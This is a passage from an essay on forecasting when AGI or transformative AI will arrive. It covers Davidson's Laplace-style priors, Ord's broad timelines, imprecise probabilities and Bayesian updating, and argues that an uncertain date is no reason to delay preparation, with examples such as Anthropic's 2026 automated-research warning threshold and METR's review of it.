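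Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. After *n* real failures, there is one success among *n* + 2 trials, so the chance at the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). But the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Anybody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those numbers in 1956.

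Davidson's solution is to keep the one imaginary success but allow more imaginary failures. Call their number *b*. The chance at the first trial is then *f* = 1/(1 + *b*), so 1 + *b* = 1/*f*. Every real failure adds one more trial to the total, and after *n* of them the chance at the next trial is

1/(1 + *b* + *n*) = 1/(1/*f* + *n*).

Take *f* = 1/300 and count the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 as failures. The chance for 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. To get the chance by 2100, multiply together the chances of failing in each of the next 74 years:

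369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443 = 369/443 ≈ 0.83.

Nearly everything cancels, leaving an 83% chance of failure, and so a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, before counting any evidence of progress.

The person in isolation may also doubt that AGI is possible at all. Suppose that in 1956 she put 20% on "never". If AGI is impossible, 70 failures are certain. If it is possible, the chance of 70 failures is 299/369, or 81%. By Bayes' rule, her probability of "never" should now be

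0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81) ≈ 0.24.

So seventy years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible only from 20% to about 24%, because someone who expected the work to be this hard would have expected most of those failures anyway. That increase is too small to support the claim, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be impossible because researchers have been trying for so long.

The result depends heavily on *f*. Davidson looked at 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved. The median time was 75 years, but the list leaves out failures, so it makes success look too easy. To allow for this, he assumed a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years, which gives *f* = 1/300. He got about 1/170 from a collection of notable mathematical conjectures. He considers all these arguments weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The next table applies his rule to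 70 failures. The second and third columns assume that AGI is possible, and the last two start from a 20% chance that it isn't.

| First-trial probability *f* | Chance in 2027 | Chance by 2100 | "Never" after 70 years | Chance by 2100, allowing for "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 6% | 21% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 17% | 24% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 38% | 38% | 24% |
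| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 51% | 95% | 3% |

The most optimistic assumption about difficulty, in the bottom row, gives the lowest chance of AGI by 2100. This is strange but correct, because if AGI would have been easy provided it was possible, then 70 years without it are very strong evidence that it is impossible. Davidson treats such large jumps towards "never" as a reason to reject high values of *f*.

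Research effort or computing power may also be better to count than calendar years, since AI research now involves far more people and computers than in 1960. Davidson tried counting a trial for each 1% increase in the total research effort so far, and for each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. As of 2021, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. When he combined them and initially gave "never" a 10% probability, he got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% for 2036.

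A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, calls the method useless because AGI research has no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to assign to one. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical trials. He also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which gave much lower chances in the early years. After about 50 years the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because someone in isolation can't know how many steps remain. This answers the complaint about identical trials fairly well, but it doesn't help much with choosing *f*, which is still mostly a guess.

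The rule's biggest omission, which Davidson made deliberately, is evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what AI researchers expect. In 2021 he thought leaving this out made the rule's near-term chances too high, because AI systems were so far from AGI. For most forecasters in late 2026, the omitted evidence suggests those chances are too low. Someone who has seen a machine prove the Navier–Stokes result should raise next year's chance above the rule's 0.27%, just as a doctor should adjust a disease's average rate after seeing the patient's test results.

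The rule also assumes that nobody has built AGI yet. That is a safe assumption by Davidson's standard, but Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors think AGI is already here by theirs. If they are right, at least one of the last few "failures" was a success, and there is nothing left to forecast. Someone who gives their view a 10% chance should put 10% on AGI having already arrived and apply the rule only to the other 90%.

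### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord thinks that nearly everybody should have a "broad timeline", a distribution that gives real weight both to the next few years and to dates several decades away. His argument has three premises:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree widely about the date.
2. Few of us have good reason to think that we see the matter more clearly than all of those who disagree with us.
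3. Many of these people are very unsure themselves.

The second premise is about what philosophers call epistemic peers, people who are about as well placed to judge a question as you are. When two peers disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. A narrow distribution centered on one peer's own view gives the other's view almost no chance.

To support the third premise, Ord cites forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but all three distributions were wide enough to overlap considerably. Ord thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach. A few prominent people have been far more confident. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would "almost certainly" exist by 2030. Such exceptions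 don't contradict the premise, which is only that many experts are unsure.

Ord's own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. That leaves a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never happens.

#### Unequal evidence and unequal records

The second premise is the weak one because people forecasting AI don't all have the same evidence. METR's investigators saw evidence inside Anthropic that the public can't see. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than they should. An outsider who disagrees with METR about how fast Anthropic is improving is not METR's peer on that question and should mostly defer. But METR has no private evidence about how long it will take to build a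 machine that learns on the job, so it deserves much less deference about when machines will reach human-level reasoning.

Simple averaging can give the wrong answer even when everyone is equally competent. Suppose two investigators both start with a 50% chance that AI will soon automate research. One inspects Anthropic, the other inspects OpenAI, and each finds independent evidence that raises the chance to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Averaging their forecasts gives 80%, but combining their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had instead read the same METR report, 80% would be right. Current forecasts of short timelines are closer to this case of shared evidence, because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic.

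Track records also justify unequal weights, but only moderately unequal ones. Superforecasters did worst in Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts, despite their excellent general records, and nobody has a record on the milestone itself. To see how much the weights matter, suppose one group puts 80% on arrival before 2031 and 5% after 2045, and another puts 10% before 2031 and 50% after 2045. If they count equally, the average is 45% before 2031 and about 28% after 2045. If the first group counts nine times as much, the average is 73% before 2031 and still nearly 10% after 2045, almost twice that group's own figure. So Ord's conclusion holds under unequal weights, unless they are extreme.

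Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their reasoning, such as what to infer from failed predictions, their overall date rarely moved. He suspected that they hadn't based the date on the reasons they had discussed, and that this might be true of his own forecasts. If so, experts disagree partly because their hunches differ, and averaging those hunches doesn't turn them into evidence. But this doesn't support a narrow distribution either. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for HLMI was 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable.

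#### Whether new evidence justifies a narrower spread

Ord wrote before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues responded to it by concentrating much more of their probability on 2027. This is consistent in principle with Ord's argument. If strong enough evidence appears, peers should converge, and a forecaster who kept the same broad distribution even then would be ignoring the evidence.

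How strongly METR's finding supports an early date depends on the milestone. The finding is much more likely if AI is about to take over AI research than if that is decades away, so it supports an early date for a superhuman AI researcher. The main argument that human-level reasoning across all the tasks people reason about will arrive late is that progress will be fast on tasks computers can check and slow elsewhere. Someone with this view could have expected an acceleration at Anthropic almost as readily as Lifland did. The finding is therefore a good reason to put more probability on the next few years, but a much weaker reason to rule out much later dates.

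Bayes' rule also shows how much trust a model should lose when it is as surprised as the one that Lifland and colleagues use, which had put the chance of so much acceleration below 4%. Suppose a reader had been 90% confident in that model, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such an acceleration was 30%. Her confidence in the model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.55.

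She has learned that AI is moving faster than she thought, which should shift her distribution earlier, and that she understands it less well than she thought, which should widen the distribution. Mowshowitz similarly argues that with exponential growth, small changes in how fast things accelerate can change the date dramatically. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the default expectation.

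### Ranges in place of precise probabilities

A more radical response is that nobody should give a precise distribution, even a broad one. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits James Joyce with a particularly clear statement of this view. Joyce holds that people should refrain from assigning precise probabilities when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. A person's state of belief is then the set of all probability distributions that the evidence doesn't exclude. She might say that the chance of HLMI by 2040 is between 10% and 80%, and refuse to call any number in between her best estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a long history of such models and growing interest in them. Radzvilas, in *Ambiguity coherence and performance*, says that one reason to prefer them to standard models is that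 they can represent ambiguity.

AI forecasting looks like a good case for imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of one. Davidson's method gives 1% or 18% for the same event, depending on choices he calls highly subjective. Ord mentions that the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. A number that evidence can move so far may never have meant much. In a thesis on the subject, the philosopher Lee Elkin considers using a set of probabilities when peers disagree, since averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement.

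Elga's objection is about what such a person should do. Suppose someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other. The first pays $15 if HLMI does not arrive by 2040 and costs her $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it does arrive and costs her $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. With a probability *p* of arrival, the expected values are

first bet: 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*,

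second bet: 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10.

The first bet is worth taking if *p* is below 60% and the second if *p* is above 40%, so anyone with a precise probability will take at least one. But if her probability ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some values in that range and bad at others. Many proposed rules for imprecise probabilities let her refuse both bets, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

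She could avoid the problem by acting on the midpoint of her range, 45%. According to a discussion of *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga considers this self-defeating. She had a range because the evidence doesn't single out any number, and the midpoint rule singles one out. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational. She could also argue that, if she knows both bets are coming, she should evaluate them together, and then taking both is better than refusing both at every probability in her range. That seems a sensible way to plan, though it doesn't help if the second offer is a surprise.

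A set of probabilities can also be so wide that nobody learns anything from experience. Davidson's general formula allows for *a* imaginary successes and gives a chance of 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*a*) after *n* failures. If *a* is large, failures hardly change the estimate. For someone who refuses to rule out any value of *f* or *a*, the chance for next year could be anything between 0 and 1 after 70 failures, and still could be after another thousand. So even a defender of ranges has to exclude some values, which takes the kind of judgement she wanted to avoid.

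Writing scenarios is a less formal alternative. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might take over research, which helps readers notice dependencies that a curve leaves out. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, and often more convincing. Without probabilities, a ministry also can't use a set of scenarios to decide how much to spend on each.

Ranges are most useful for checking whether a decision depends on the exact probability. If a planner would make the same decision at 10% and at 80%, arguing about the exact number is a waste of time. Otherwise, she still has to choose, and by choosing she acts as if the probability were above or below some threshold. I don't see how declining to name a number improves her choice, so it seems better to report a broad but precise distribution, along with how far it moves under other reasonable assumptions.

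### What should move the estimate

Evidence should change a forecast to the extent that early-arrival and late-arrival views predicted different things. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if arrival is early / chance of the evidence if it is late).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that machines will match human reasoning within five years, which is odds of 3 to 7. If she then sees a result that is twice as likely if they will as if they won't, her odds should become 6 to 7, or about 46%. If the result is equally likely either way, her forecast shouldn't change, however impressive the result is.

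The same report can therefore reasonably lead two people to revise their forecasts by different amounts. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's assessment because he already expected something like it. He mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so Greenblatt had much more to revise. A forecaster also contradicts her own forecast if she expects to revise it in one direction. If she is confident that next month's news will make her dates earlier, she should make them earlier now.

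Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median forecast for the full automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons included METR's revised time horizons, results from newly tested models and a faster estimated doubling time, but the third follows largely from the first two. In August, Lifland and colleagues added data on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their dates hardly changed, but they became somewhat more confident in them, which is reasonable when a different kind of evidence supports similar dates.

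For human-level reasoning, the most informative observations concern the weaknesses that remain:

| Observation | Effect on the expected date |
|---|---|
| Agents do a week of open-ended research that experts accept, with few corrections | Much earlier |
| An agent on a year-long project stops repeating its early mistakes | Much earlier |
| A new model gets a top score on another automatically marked benchmark | Slightly earlier, since both sides expect it |
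| Benchmark scores keep rising but reliability at real work does not | Later |
| Investment in computing power and research falls sharply | Later |
| Governments enforce a long pause | Later, with no effect on whether it is possible |

Economic evidence is harder to interpret. Davidson notes that US output per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that any technology will soon speed up growth much. But several models based on the much longer history of world output predict faster growth this century. A forecaster should move the expected date of human-level machine reasoning later if they trust the US record more, and earlier if they trust the world record more.

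The best way to account for a possible deliberate slowdown is to make two forecasts, one with it and one without. For example, if the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 55% without a slowdown and zero with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%. News that governments had agreed to a slowdown would sharply lower the overall forecast without changing what anyone believes about the technology.

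Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence about when it will arrive. Davidson illustrates this with a button that, depending on a coin toss, makes a noise on either 80% or 1% of presses. Before the first press, the chance of a noise is 40.5%. If the button stays silent, the chance that it is the noisy kind drops from 50% to about 17%, and the chance of a noise on the next press drops to 14%. Under his rule for AGI, another year without success lowers the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371. Forecasters who have put most of their probability on 2027 are much closer to the button case. If that year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed development, they should move a long way towards the slower views.

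## Why an unknown date is not by itself a reason to wait

Machines might match human reasoning in three years or in a hundred, and Toby Ord's Forethought essay warns officials against waiting to find out which before they act. He expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He also warns officials against planning for whichever credible date they like best. A mayor told that the volcano beside the town had a 20% chance of erupting next year would be irresponsible to carry on as if it wouldn't.

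### The argument for starting now

The case for starting now rests on four claims:

1. There is a real chance that the milestone arrives within the planning period.
2. Being unready when it arrives would be costly.
3. At least some useful preparation takes a long time.
4. A warning that decision-makers accept may leave less time than the preparation takes.

If all four are true, at least some preparation should begin before anyone knows the date. The argument doesn't require the milestone to be likely, or all preparation to start at once. It may hold for a teacher-training reform that takes ten years but not for a security update that a company can install in a week.

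The second claim is about AI's effects on the world, so how closely AI resembles humans matters little. A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation may leave most institutions largely unchanged. The example below uses Ord's forecasts because they are for transformative AI, which by definition changes civilisation.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that a preparation takes *L* years and helps only if it is finished before the AI arrives. A planner can start now or *w* years from now. If the AI arrives within *L* years, she is too late either way, and if it arrives after *L* + *w* years, she is in time either way. Her choice matters only if it arrives in between. Starting now therefore pays when

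P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *w*) × *D* > *C*.

Here *T* is the number of years until the AI arrives, *D* is the loss we would avoid by being ready, and *C* is the extra cost of starting now instead of later.

Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within about twelve. Suppose a government needs five years to recruit and train AI inspectors, and is considering waiting seven years to start. The delay matters if the AI arrives between five and twelve years from now, which has a probability of 50% − 20% = 30%. Someone who doubts that such AI is possible could halve this to 15%, but that would count some of the doubt twice, because Ord's distribution already includes some chance that it never arrives.

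The extra cost *C* is usually much less than the full cost, because a government that waits still expects to pay later. If the programme costs $10 million and the interest rate is 3%, waiting seven years saves about $1.9 million. At a probability of 15%, starting now is worthwhile if being ready would avoid a loss of more than $12.5 million, which is only a little more than the programme costs. (This leaves out whatever the government might learn while it waits, which can be worth far more than the interest.)

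The table gives the probability for other lead times and delays, using only the points on Ord's distribution that he states.

| Lead time | Delay | Delay matters if AI arrives | Probability | Halved for extra doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 3 to 5 years from now | 10% | 5% |
| 3 years | 9 years | 3 to 12 years from now | 40% | 20% |
| 5 years | 7 years | 5 to 12 years from now | 30% | 15% |
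| 12 years | 88 years | 12 to 100 years from now | 40% | 20% |

Short delays add up. Spread evenly over seven years, the 30% comes to about 4% a year, which an official could easily accept each time the budget is tight, but seven such decisions add up to the full 30%. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, recalls the same habit among donors to his research institute. People who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" a year later.

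### When waiting is right

The argument fails if AI is very unlikely to arrive between *L* and *L* + *w*. A planner who is almost sure that AI won't arrive for fifty years can safely postpone a five-year programme, and one who is almost sure that it will arrive within two years has no reason to start, because the programme would finish too late. Long programmes make most sense for people who are unsure of the date, so not knowing it is a strange reason to postpone them.

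A small probability can still matter. Tom Davidson's calculation is for someone who knows nothing about AI except how long researchers have failed to build AGI. It gives about 1.4% for the same seven years, assuming a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year of research and a 20% initial chance that AGI would never be built. The $10 million programme would then have to avoid a loss of about $136 million to justify starting immediately. Many preparations wouldn't meet that threshold, but some would.

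The argument also fails if people can count on enough warning. A planner who knew that an accepted warning would come at least five years ahead could wait for it and lose nothing. Ord's distribution gives a 70% chance of arrival between five and a hundred years from now. If the warning has an even chance of coming too late for a five-year programme, there is a 35% chance that the programme will be ready in time only if it starts now. If the planner is 95% sure of getting five years' notice, that chance falls to 3.5%.

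Early work can also be useless. Someone who believed Herbert Simon in 1965 might have spent years writing safety rules for the machines he expected by 1985. The rules would probably have covered programs that follow hand-written instructions, and few would apply to a neural network. Such preparation is useless however likely AI is, and some early work could do harm.

Lead times may also shrink. If AI makes security research five times faster, a five-year research programme takes one year and can start later. This is a good reason to postpone work that AI will soon do well, such as searching software for flaws, but a much weaker reason to postpone a treaty, which governments still have to negotiate and parliaments ratify. The same AI may also be bringing the milestone closer.

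### Mars, asteroids and aliens

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he compares worrying about evil superintelligence today to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes him as adding that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

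If the comparison is fair, the first and last premises are false. Overpopulation on Mars is a very long way off, and it would develop slowly and visibly. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 3% a year would need about 230 years to reach a million. There is also little anyone could usefully do about it now.

Ng did think that human-like AI was about that far away. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 Splinter interview, he said he saw no "realistic path" to it from the work of the time. He told Stanford News, in *Stanford's Robot Makers*, that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years. Someone confident of that should wait. But the comparison requires more confidence than "might" expresses, because a person who thinks AI might be centuries away hasn't ruled out that it is decades away. A confident forecast of centuries is also much harder to defend now that machines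 have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

Ng's comparison was only about hostile machines. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng made it at a conference where he also predicted that AI would take people's jobs, so a labour ministry can't cite him as a reason to do nothing.

A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion, complains that Ng illustrated his point with a problem that is obviously not worth working on yet, when the dispute is over whether AI is such a problem. The same discussion includes a paraphrase of a milder view from Yann LeCun, who thought that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was. He thought people should discuss these issues but not act yet, partly because the public overestimated the risk. Discussion takes little effort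 and may shorten the preparation later. But LeCun's advice is safe only if people can see that human-level AI is near while they still have time to act.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Human-level AI, unlike overpopulation on Mars, is something developers are trying to bring about.

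Russell also imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. In another example, an advanced alien civilisation writes that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. Yudkowsky uses a version of the alien story to ask people who say it is too early to act what should be done, and how many years before the aliens land. The question is fair, since people who have thought about it should be able to answer. If they cannot, they are probably just putting it off.

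These analogies are good replies to the claim that a distant event can't matter yet. They are less useful for an uncertain event, because in them the asteroid and the aliens are definitely coming. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within days, after more observations, the estimate had fallen almost to zero. Waiting was sensible there because telescopes could settle the question quickly and there would still be years to act. No measurement of AI progress has settled the date in that way.

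People who are confident that AI is far off should be able to say what it won't do soon. Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said that a robot wouldn't be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. Within a few months, the best Winograd result had risen from between 50% and 60% to about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence didn't come from a worked-out model of progress. This is one anecdote from someone with a strong opinion, and both predictions may well have been right. People who say AGI is imminent should also have to say what AI won't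 do soon.

### Small probabilities and large stakes

Another objection is that the argument multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger promises that if his victim hands over a wallet, he will return tomorrow with a reward. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. If a method of deciding leads the victim to accept, something is wrong with the method.

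A 15% probability isn't tiny, though, and the inspectors had to avoid a loss of only $12.5 million. But that calculation assumed that the programme would work. A more careful one multiplies the 15% by the chance that being unready would lead to serious harm, and then by the chance that this particular programme would prevent it. With 20% and 5% for these, the result is

0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0015,

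or about 1 in 670. People insure their houses against fires that are roughly that unlikely in any given year. A government that spent an extra $1 billion on such a programme would need the harm it might prevent to be worth more than about $670 billion, which is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. The harm would have to be severe, but the financial crisis of 2008 cost more than that.

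The three inputs are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high, and the government would need to prevent a loss of $18 trillion to justify preparing. So the calculation can justify preparing for something on the scale of a world war, but it is too rough to decide closer cases.

The objection is stronger for an individual. A donor who gives $100 may change the chance of success by one in a billion or less, so her reasons for giving depend almost entirely on how large she thinks the stakes are. She can reasonably distrust a number that small if she can't check it. But most of these preparations fall to governments and large companies, which can change the odds noticeably.

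### Whether there will be a warning

Yudkowsky argues that gradual progress won't give plenty of notice, though many people who accept that preparation takes time expect it to. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough.

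Yudkowsky thinks each student was afraid of looking foolish and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but when it goes off, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He expects many signs that AGI is close but no alarm, because people will be able to argue about each sign until somebody has built AGI.

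He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives Wright's estimate as a thousand years. The page also notes that Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and warned the US government about them in 1939, but couldn't have known that the first test was six years away.

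The difference between fifty years and a thousand shows how loosely people remember such remarks. The examples also include only technologies that arrived, and a collection of failed promises, starting with Simon's, would make experts look much too optimistic. Still, the cases show that even insiders can't count on a few years' notice.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay uses a 20-sided die to show how a reasonable forecaster can be surprised. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If AI depends on a few ideas that could come in any year, forecasters could make no mistakes and still have no warning. The example also shows a problem with waiting without saying what for, because the reasons for waiting will be just as good next year, and every year after that, until AI arrives.

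Progress in AI isn't entirely like rolling a die, since benchmark scores and time horizons rise before a system reaches a given level, but people haven't agreed on what those increases mean. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts that many people once suggested AGI would be imminent when AI could beat humans at chess or Go, pass a Turing test or create art. AI has since done all of these, and there was no general agreement that AGI was near.

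People also get used to progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that abilities which would have been startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates, making it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. They lead the work on the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. The first edition came out in January 2025, and the field moved so far that they had to publish an early update later that year. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

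That first edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave governments unprepared or make it too late to act. The dilemma is harder for some measures than for others. Weak evidence is enough to justify a measure that is cheap and slow to put in place, because little money is wasted if it proves unnecessary, while being late would do a lot of harm. A measure that is expensive but quick to put in place can wait for better evidence.

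Warning time could also shrink just when people need it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports estimates, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automating AI research could make progress two to twenty times as fast. At ten times the speed, five years of progress would take six months. Planners who had based their warning time on past progress would have a tenth of the time they expected.

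Yudkowsky's conclusion that there will never be an alarm is still too strong. Another reader pointed out that people leave when a fire alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to do it. Governments and companies could likewise choose a milestone in advance, agree on what they will do when AI reaches it, and practise. Some companies have tried setting milestones for particular abilities. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google publicly acknowledged that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" after improving at tasks relevant to cyberattacks.

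### A threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic set itself a similar warning threshold for automated AI research, and events in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell when one has been reached. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez explains that by the time its AI reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

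In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report about its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

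On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

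Anthropic knew that its research was speeding up and said so. The disagreement is over whether a number very close to two had reached two. But a threshold can't work as an alarm if people can't tell whether they have crossed it. METR's estimate for October was also about two, with a wide margin either way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. One remedy is to take the planned precautions as soon as a crossing is plausible. This would cause more false alarms, which is reasonable if taking the precautions unnecessarily does little harm compared with taking them late.

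Sixteen weeks passed between 15 July and METR's review, which required access that almost no other outsider has. That delay hardly matters for a five-year programme. It matters much more that nobody knows how long after the threshold the serious consequences would come. In their timelines update of November 2026, Eli Lifland and his colleagues wrote that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If they are right, a crossing in July 2026 left less than 18 months to prepare, even for someone who recognised it that day. If nothing transformative happens until 2038, Ord's median date, it left nearly twelve years. A five-year programme that began at the crossing would finish in time only in the second case, with years to spare.

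A warning does not guarantee a response either. On 12 September, while METR was still collecting evidence, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". KSL reports both the essay and METR's finding that Anthropic itself was speeding up. Anthropic said in a statement in ETV Bharat that its promised analysis will also cover where it stands against its own safety policy.

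### Waiting in order to learn

A planner who waits may learn something useful, which is a better argument for delay than the date being distant or uncertain. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the prospect of learning more affects an irreversible decision.

Suppose a government could dam a valley for a gain of 110. If left alone, the valley will be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal chances, so its expected value is 100. If the government has to decide now, it should build. But suppose it can first spend a year studying the valley, which would reduce the dam's value to 100. If the valley proves worthless, the government builds and gets 100. Otherwise it keeps a valley worth 200. The average is 150, which is 40 more than it would get by building at once. A planner who compares only the expected values of the dam and the valley overlooks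 that flooding the valley now removes the chance to act on what the study would show.

With AI, irreversibility can favour either early caution or delay, depending on who is waiting and for what. If a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the company has reason to hold back. But a government usually can't recover money it spends on preparations, which is a reason to delay spending it.

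For example, a ministry is considering retraining centres that would cost $100 million. It thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will make them necessary. If it starts now, it pays whether or not they turn out to be needed. If it waits, it will know for certain whether it needs them and will pay only if it does, but by then it may be too late. The table shows how much risk of being late it should accept.

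| Loss the centres would avoid | Expected gain from starting now | Expected gain from waiting, if never too late | Start now if the chance of being too late is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $20 million | $80 million | 75% |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $360 million | 17% |
| $10 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.96 billion | 1.5% |

In the first row, starting now has a positive expected gain, but waiting is still better unless it would very probably make the ministry late. This is a limit of the simple lead-time model, which counts only interest and similar costs of starting early. The advantage of waiting soon disappears as the loss grows relative to the cost. In the last row, a 2% chance of being late is enough to justify starting now.

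The table also assumes that the ministry will learn everything it needs to know by waiting. If Ord and Yudkowsky are right that the date will stay uncertain until very late, the ministry may learn almost nothing about it by waiting, and then the 40% hardly changes. It might still learn other things, such as which jobs AI affects first, and that could be a reason to wait before deciding what the centres should teach.

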